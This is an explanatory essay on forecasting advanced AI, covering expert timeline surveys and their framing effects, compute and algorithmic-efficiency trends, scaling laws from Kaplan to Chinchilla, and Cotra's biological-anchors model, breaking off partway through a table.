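# From predicting AGI dates to measuring compute, hardware, data and algorithmic efficiency

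## Asking experts for a date, and why the answers were hard to use

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach some level of ability and how much will change when they do. There are two main methods. One is to ask people for a direct timeline estimate, which is either a date or the probability that AI will reach that level by a given date. The other is to measure how fast the inputs to AI systems (computation, chips, data, money and better algorithms) have been growing, and extrapolate the trends.

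In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) call the two families of forecasting methods judgmental and statistical. Their best example of a statistical forecast comes from chess. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the strongest chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the curve, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most later work has tracked inputs rather than measures of performance like chess ratings.

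Until about 2018, the best-known forecasts of advanced AI came from asking experts for dates. Since then, a few specialist groups, including OpenAI's Foresight team, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the research institute Epoch AI, have put growing effort into measuring inputs such as compute and data. This was a change of emphasis, since surveys have continued and people have used the measured trends to forecast dates. Supporters of measurement argue that it constrains speculation. Critics answer that measured inputs are a poor guide to how AI will affect the world, which is what most people want to know.

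### Terms and units

Three terms recur in these forecasts. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no settled definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at human level or better across many domains, where "most" could mean 51%. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the term used in the surveys, is much stricter. It requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so a machine that could do only 99 tasks in 100 would not qualify. *Transformative AI* (TAI) is AI whose effect on society is as large as that of the industrial revolution. A system that could do only 30 tasks in 100 would count as TAI if it changed society that much.

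The inputs have proper units. A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as 2.5 × 1.2, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. An imaginary chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and costs $20,000 has a *hardware price-performance*, or computing speed per dollar of hardware, of 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. If 1,000 of these chips train a model at full speed for a million seconds, about twelve days, the model's *training compute*, the total number of operations used to train it, is 10²⁴ FLOP. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger. *Doubling time* is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. With a doubling time of six months, training compute grows fourfold in a year and tenfold in about 20 months.

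Researchers also find ways to do more with the same computation. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching a test score took 10²⁴ FLOP in a base year and takes 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP two years later, efficiency has risen fourfold. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by that gain, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in the later year is equivalent to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year.

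### What the surveys found

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series at University College London in 1972, and most thought human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years off. Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom gave a short questionnaire to four groups of experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

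Choosing which experts to ask was already a problem. Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from the list of most-cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI, a speciality whose members might well expect AGI sooner. Walsh surveyed a broader group and got later medians, 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists. The median for non-experts, who were readers of an online article about a poker-playing program, was 2039.

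The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, from the nonprofit AI Impacts, is now the most cited series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first wave, in 2016, for which the team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 waves, and the 2023 wave drew on six publication venues. Some respondents were asked about HLMI, and others about the *full automation of labor*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

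| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labor, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, rather than a single year. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, average all the curves, and take the year in which the average crosses 50% as the headline year. That year may not match any respondent's own forecast.

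In late 2019, between the first two waves, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey and got a date of 2060, as they report in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. That group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, promised the results soon, but RAND's overview from early 2026 still treats the 2023 wave as the latest large survey. The newest comparable figures come from a different panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding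 records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Including the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100 would move the experts' even-odds year to somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

### How far the answer moves

The largest gap in the table is between its last two columns. In the 2023 survey, the even-odds year was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the second date is 69 years later. The gap has exceeded 60 years in every wave, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the task question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and only the occupation question followed a series about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Either difference might matter, but it is hard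 to see how either could account for 69 years.

Answers to the HLMI question also depend on how it is asked. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and supply the years, while the other half get fixed years and supply the probabilities. The two versions are logically equivalent, but in 2023 the first put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same split in the raw answers. The median respondent asked for years gave 20 years for a 50% chance, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40. Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts, so the published figure averages the two.

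The forecast date also depends on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski pooled tasks with occupations, took medians where earlier analyses had taken means, and arrived at 2073 from the same 2023 data. This is a defensible choice rather than a correction, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that switching to medians is an improvement. The reanalysis also shows how little the respondents agree, with the middle half giving automation by 2048 anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance. Readers of the published papers seldom learn about any of this. Of seven articles that cited the preprint's figures for either question, six gave only the HLMI year and one gave both years.

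The forecasts also changed from one survey to the next, and by uneven amounts. The HLMI year shifted by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by thirteen between 2022 and 2023, while the full-automation year moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers should change their minds after a large surprise, but it is odd that they changed some forecasts so much more than others. Over the same fourteen months, forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Dates that are only a few years off have less room to move, which explains part of the contrast. The rest suggests that respondents were not deriving the distant date from the nearer ones.

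Forecasts also varied with where respondents went to university. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with degrees from North America. Seniority and citation counts did not predict respondents' forecasts.

The RAND overview by Sarma and colleagues is a convenient place to look up such figures, but language models did the primary drafting, while people directed, fact-checked and revised it. Its headline years match those of Grace and colleagues, but two details do not. It says that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, whereas the survey question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". It also puts the framing effect within a single definition at ten to 15 years, but for HLMI in 2023 the effect was 17 years. The first error is more serious because it offers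 an explanation for the 69-year gap that the question's wording rules out. Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way, a possibility that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) raise in their preprint.

### Why a date is hard to use

The answers were hard to use partly because the target is vague. Müller and Bostrom define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In the AI Impacts surveys, HLMI means doing every task, at lower cost than human workers. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it covers only cognitive tasks. The median forecast in that survey was 2030, though its respondents were also a different group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted in 2020 that there is no metric for progress towards HLMI. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to define AGI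 precisely, as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even so, its question is resolved by a majority vote of the panel. Better definitions would solve only part of the problem, since Sarma and colleagues find that people with the same definition and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

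The experts also get no timely feedback on their answers. A weather forecaster learns the next morning whether the forecast was right, but someone who answered 2061 in 2016 must wait decades to learn whether to trust the reasoning behind that date. Grace and colleagues saw this problem from the start and hoped that the nearer milestones in their survey would show which experts were reliable.

Short-range forecasts can be checked, sometimes soon after they are made. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. But a good short-range record may not help much in judging someone's long-range forecasts. Epoch AI's *How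 well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups did about equally well on questions about 2025.

That result suggests that the most practical defect of a bare date may be that it hides disagreement. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the short-timeline scenario "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Two such people can agree on next year's test scores but disagree about what those scores will mean for the world. Two people may also both say 2045 for different reasons, one expecting a shortage of chips and the other expecting plenty of chips but a missing idea. A planner who sees only "2045" won't know which of these to prepare for.

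Survey designers have made improvements by asking for something other than a date. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight experts and ten superforecasters made predictions conditional on several hypothetical developments, to find where they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute collects respondents' written reasons, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports more than 460,000 words of them from its first three waves.

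### The case for asking anyway

Some common complaints about the surveys are weak. A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace adds that the invitations kept the topic vague, that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so people who dropped out because they were bored or annoyed probably didn't skew the result much.

The better argument for asking experts is that they know which problems in their own area have resisted for years and which have begun to give way, and most of that knowledge never enters a dataset. In the 2023 wave, 60% said that their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, against 17% who said the first half. Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, cheaper computing, data,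 funding and better algorithms. Respondents gave cheaper computing the largest effect, but the other four were not far behind, which is some evidence against the view that computing explains nearly everything. The evidence is weak because suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100% and may have misread the question.

A government deciding whether to regulate a technology or speed it up has to rely on some guess about the future, whether or not it states one. Grace grants that trustworthy quantitative models would be better where they exist, but argues that without them, the guesses of many informed people are better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is deciding.

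It is unclear whether such models exist. Grace and colleagues list the median years from several attempts to calculate a date, which range from 2052, for a model that estimates the computation required by comparison with brains, to beyond 3000. The judgment-based forecasts they also list, excluding their own full-automation question, range from 2031 to 2060.

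## The first measurements of compute and efficiency, 2018 to 2020

*AI and Compute*, published by OpenAI in May 2018, estimates the training compute of 15 well-known systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. Over that time, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Under Moore's law, the long-running trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, it would have grown sevenfold.

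OpenAI counted compute because the other two drivers of progress it named, data and better algorithms, are much harder to measure. It chose the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because it judged that number most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

Few developers published that number, so the team estimated it in two ways. The first was to count operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process an image, each step is two operations, and training triples the total because the network also has to be adjusted after each prediction. Over 90 passes through 1.2 million images, that comes to just under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The second was to work from the hardware. AlexNet's developers had used two graphics chips for five to six days, which also gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP if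 the chips ran at a third of their top speed. OpenAI found that the two methods often agreed well, though it aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough to measure a 300,000-fold rise, because even a threefold error at each end, in opposite directions, would leave the doubling time between about three and four months.

The choice of systems is a bigger weakness. OpenAI picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate it. A trend line through only 15 such systems depends heavily on the last few, and later counts with many more systems put the doubling time closer to six months. An addendum extended the data back to 1959, with estimates accurate only to an order of magnitude, and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. OpenAI attributed the faster growth after 2012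 mainly to researchers continually finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and less to better chips.

### How long anyone could pay for it

Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when the growth in compute would become too expensive to continue. Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes as OpenAI's original figure. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in just under a year. The price of a unit of computation was falling only tenfold every four to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

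Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary runs, at roughly $10 million. Amazon and Google each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, and Carey took that as the most a private company could spend on one experiment. That is 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, and spending would reach it in 3.5 to 4.5 years if the trend continued. The United States government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. That would allow the trend to continue for five to six years in total. If new hardware made computation 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could last another three to four years. Carey therefore thought it could last ten years at most, and stressed that it could end much sooner if AI research returned less than investors hoped.

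Carey's extrapolation also suggested that, before the money ran out, the largest experiment might use as much computation as simulating a human brain from birth to age 18. Estimates of that amount range from about 2 × 10²² to 6 × 10³³ FLOP, because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail must be simulated. AlphaGo Zero had already passed the lowest estimate, and the trend would pass the median, about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, within 3.5 years, but the highest was out of reach.

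*On AI and Compute*, a forum post, discusses Carey's analysis alongside one by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Garfinkel was pessimistic about what OpenAI's finding implied for AI progress, largely because the trend would soon have to stop. On Carey's figures, the trend might reach the amount of computation needed for human-level AI before then. Both readings are consistent with OpenAI's numbers, because OpenAI had not measured how much computation human-level AI needs.

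### Measuring better algorithms

Algorithmic progress was another of OpenAI's three drivers, alongside compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured it in units of computation. Researchers usually report algorithmic progress as a higher score on some test, but a one-point gain in image recognition is hard to compare with a one-point gain in translation. Hernandez and Brown held the score fixed and measured how much less computation later designs needed to reach it.

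Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as their target. AlexNet's five best guesses include the right label 79.1% of the time. They then trained later networks, mostly from open-source code, on the same images and noted when each one matched AlexNet. They calculated the compute used by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images and the number of passes through them. Since every network used the same images, any saving had to come from fewer passes or fewer operations per image.

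| Network | Total reduction | Reduction in passes | Reduction in compute per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 11 | 0.38 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 44 | 22 | 2.0 |

Each pass through the training data took more compute for GoogLeNet than for AlexNet, but GoogLeNet needed only an eleventh as many passes. EfficientNet needed four passes to AlexNet's 90, and each took half as much compute. By 2019, matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute than training AlexNet had, so the compute required had halved every 16 months. Moore's law made computation about 11 times cheaper over the same period.

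The 44-fold gain is uncertain because it depends partly on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold and the halving time about 18 months. At first, many later networks caught up with AlexNet at exactly the 31st pass, when the standard training recipe cuts the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training) by a factor of ten. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cut with a gradual one, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. They left AlexNet on its original schedule, so some of the gain may come from the schedule rather than the newer designs.

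The rate varied by task. For a higher ImageNet score, the halving time was similar, at 17 months. For English-to-French translation, the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, halving about every six months. The rate also depended on the unit of measurement. In a public contest to train an image classifier cheaply, the cost in dollars fell 184-fold in less than a year, because dollar cost also reflects cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips.

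Hernandez and Brown could multiply the two trends because both were in the same unit. The largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and by 2018 each operation achieved 25 times as much, so effective compute had risen 7.5 million-fold. They called this estimate speculative because it applies a rate from image recognition to systems that play games and process language. On balance they thought 25 was too low. Their method measures progress only after some system has reached the target, so it leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems, and they argued that such firsts might represent a factor of 100 or more. But they had looked only at well-funded tasks on which everyone agreed there had been great progress, and they did not know whether other tasks, such as those that require reasoning, would show similar gains.

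### Scaling laws

Neither measurement shows how much a model improves when its inputs grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with as few as 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and recorded each model's *loss*, a measure of prediction error. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next.

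The loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute, used as efficiently as possible, and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a drop of about 11%. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which means it gives the right token a typical probability of 5%. With ten times the compute, its loss would be 2.67 and the probability 7%. Another factor of ten would lower the loss to 2.38. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

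Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for model size and for data, and the fit held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The shape of the network, such as its depth or width, had little effect on loss. Forecasters could now extend a trend line for performance, measured by loss, as well as for inputs. But Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do.

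Their formula also implied that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did roughly that. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

The advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and, being smaller, took less compute to run.

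Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the mistake to the learning rate, which developers normally lower gradually to a small value by the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, and they estimated how a model would do with less data from its loss partway through a long run. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was worse than a properly scheduled short run would have given. Many of their models were also very small. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a 2026 paper that surveys later scaling research, lists further causes, including how each team counted operations.

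Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as a sum of three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. E is a floor, the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for compute has no floor, which is one reason the published exponents differ so much. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares Kaplan's 0.057, from a slightly different fit, with 0.155 to 0.178 for Chinchilla. With the Chinchilla exponents, ten times the compute removes 30% to 34% of the error above the floor. That can be compatible with an 11% cut in the whole error, so an exponent is ambiguous unless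 its formula is given.

The correction also largely resolved an inconsistency that Kaplan and colleagues had found in their results. With enough compute, their compute formula predicted a lower loss than their data formula allowed for the small amount of text their recipe used. They expected the predictions to break down by about 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude. If data grows with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, the two predicted losses fall at almost the same rate, and the conflict arises only at much larger amounts of compute.

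Researchers are still revising the details. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the error margins from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods were implausibly narrow. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of both laws, and its recommended ratio of text to parameters for the largest current training runs differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100. The basic relation between compute and loss has changed less. A later fit at a far larger scale, also reported in the survey of scaling research, gave an exponent of 0.048, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.050.

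Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same compute by dividing it differently between model size and training data. That is an improvement in algorithmic efficiency, and later estimates such as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) take it into account.

### The case for measuring

Hernandez and Brown gave experts' wide disagreement about future progress in Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey as a reason for their work, arguing that measurement can "ground the discussion in evidence". Hernandez, who worked on both the compute and the efficiency studies in OpenAI's Foresight team, expanded on the argument in an interview that Koehler, Wiblin and Harris published as *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (2020).

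Hernandez said that people who discuss what AI might do one day and people who discuss what it can do now tend to talk past each other, and that outsiders have no good way to judge between them. A measurement gives both groups the same evidence to discuss. It can also be extrapolated, which Hernandez considered one of the most reliable ways to forecast, provided the forecaster has some idea of what would stop the trend. Hernandez found superforecasters' judgments compelling too, but thought most people would more readily accept a trend on a graph. OpenAI wrote its blog posts with politicians and executives in mind, and two of its staff, Greg Brockman and Jack Clark, testified to Congress about AI.

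An extrapolated trend can be checked against later results. Carey reports that Brockman told a congressional committee in 2018 that OpenAI expected the compute trend to continue for another five years. On Carey's projection, the largest run would have reached about 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2022. Gopher, one of the largest language models of the time, took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 2,000 times less, so the prediction proved badly wrong within four years. People can still disagree about measured trends. *AI and Compute*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, maintains that the 3.4-month doubling continued more or less unbroken up to GPT-3 in 2020, although GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

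An outsider can also redo the calculations. Carey's footnotes contain a small error in combining growing compute with falling prices. With the error corrected, the cost of the largest experiment rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, and the spending limits arrive three to six months earlier than Carey said. This barely changes the conclusion, but nobody can check a survey respondent's date this way. The Chinchilla correction was more important. Kaplan and colleagues' advice misled developers for about two years, until another team ran experiments that showed it was wrong and explained much of the reason. Nobody has yet explained the 69-year gap in the surveys in a similar way.

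Hernandez called AI progress "one of the fuzzier things I've ever tried to measure". A company can judge how well it is doing from its revenue and costs, but AI has no comparable measures. The compute trend had moved Hernandez only modestly towards expecting faster progress because, as Koehler and colleagues record, it could point either way. If growth in compute was driving progress and that growth is about to end, progress should slow down. If some important ability needs only ten times more compute, it could arrive soon. Hernandez said the trend was relevant to predicting progress, but it was not clear how. After the efficiency study, Hernandez also thought that any model of progress based on compute alone was "kind of doomed", because gains in algorithms multiply those in compute. Hernandez thought the best case for slow progress was that researchers mostly measure the problems on which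 they are advancing, which may not be the ones that matter most.

The argument for measurement is therefore strongest over a few years and for quantities close to the thing measured. Forecasters seem to have held much the same view, judging by a small 2020 study. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 experts to join a Delphi process, in which participants answer questions, comment on a summary of everyone's answers and then score the items in it. Fifteen experts answered the first round and 12 scored the items, on a scale from 1 to 5.

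| Method or question | Importance | Feasibility | Experts who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.4 | 6 |
| Expert elicitation | 3.38 | 3.75 | 5 for importance, 4 for feasibility |
| Combining statistical and judgmental methods | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 for importance, 5 for feasibility |
| How effective can long-term forecasting of AI progress be? | 4.1 | 2.13 | 9 |

Only five or six people scored each method, so the preference for extrapolation over expert elicitation could easily be due to chance. The group was also partly self-selected. Five of the 15 who answered had never published on the subject, whereas all 17 who did not answer had published on it. But those five worked on forecasting platforms such as prediction markets, so one might have expected them to lean towards judgment.

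More people contributed to the low rating for long-term forecasting, and it fits the other evidence from these years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues pointed out that extrapolation had worked well for technology in general, but that there was no evidence yet that it worked for AI.

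## Biological anchors: the date question turned into a compute question, 2020 and 2021

OpenAI's compute trend left open how much compute human-level AI would need. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the amount for transformative AI and then worked out when someone could afford it. The model has four parts:

- the training compute that TAI would need with the algorithms of 2020
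- how fast that need falls as algorithms improve
- how fast compute gets cheaper
- how much someone would spend on a single training run

The supply of compute in any year is the amount spent multiplied by the compute a dollar buys. The compute needed is the 2020 requirement divided by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since then. The forecast is the year when supply meets need.

In an interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra defined TAI as software that makes the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. The model covers one route to it, in which many copies of a single trained system work throughout the economy. TAI could come before anyone can afford such a system, if several specialised systems together had the same effect. It could also come later, if developers had the compute but lacked suitable data or training environments.

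### How much compute TAI would need

Cotra used past trends as a starting point for three of the four parts. The first part needed another basis because nobody had trained a transformative model. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and compared the training of TAI with the brain and its history in six ways. These comparisons are the *biological anchors*.

Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In its simplest form, the argument is that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing counts as one to ten FLOP. Processes inside the neurons could add to this, but the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses.

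Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per *subjective second*. A subjective second is the time a model needs to take in as much as a person does in one second, which is three or four words when reading. The model might need less compute than a person because it could be somewhat less capable, but human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Eyes, for example, are smaller than cameras, take fewer resources to make and have better resolution.

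Three of the anchors assume that developers train a neural network of this size with methods like those of 2020. Existing networks have a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters, which gives the transformative model about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training compute is then

F × H × K P^α

Here F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K P^α is the number of data points needed to train the model, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8. H is the *effective horizon length*, the subjective time it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

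A model that predicts text gets feedback at every word, so its horizon is very short. Cotra thought TAI might need a much longer one, because it would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas human players reach professional level in a few years. Evolution selected for efficient learning over generations that lasted months or years, so training for it might have an equally long horizon. But a shorter horizon might be enough, because human overseers can reward good steps before the final result is in, developers can break long tasks into short ones, and skills from short tasks may carry over to long ones.

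Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty and divided it into three ranges: short (one second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to 12 days) and long (12 days to 32 years). Cotra illustrated this uncertainty by supposing that a fraction *q* of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is then 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2.

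In the medium range, the middle horizon is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. At that horizon, each data point takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, for a total of 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra combined whole probability distributions rather than these central values, and got a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

Cotra also applied the formula to something developers had not yet achieved, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. With a horizon of one hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, training would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost about $200 million, which could explain why nobody had done it. (The printed formula has 10¹¹ parameters, but the result requires the 3 × 10⁹ that Cotra mentions just before.)

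The other three anchors use different comparisons:

- **Genome.** This anchor keeps the brain-like computing speed and a long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes, not through all possible brains. If this were right, the video-game learner would have cost only about $2 million, and Cotra took its absence as evidence against the anchor.
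- **Lifetime.** A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Machines need far more examples than children do, so Cotra set the median a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷.
- **Evolution.** This anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

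Cotra then ruled out amounts of compute that developers had already used. AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that were enough for TAI, some company would probably have built TAI already, and the same argument applies more weakly up to about 10²⁷ FLOP. This correction raised the lifetime median to 10²⁸ FLOP and barely changed most of the other medians.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Need halves every | Largest total fall |
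|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% | – | – |

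Retellings often give different values. Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times too high.

The weights are Cotra's own judgments, and Cotra gives reasons for them. Cotra was 90% confident that the amount of compute used by evolution, or less, would be enough. AlphaStar's training had used less computation than one second of evolution, so if machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish. Cotra was 80% confident that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, but could see how someone might say one in three. The model therefore still depends on an expert's direct estimate, but of an amount of compute rather than a year.

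### From compute to a year

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's assumptions about the supply of compute. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which would grow by 3% a year. A dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years.

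With these settings, the median for the medium-horizon anchor leads to a date in the mid-2040s:

| Year | Cost of the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Supply (FLOP) | Need (FLOP) |
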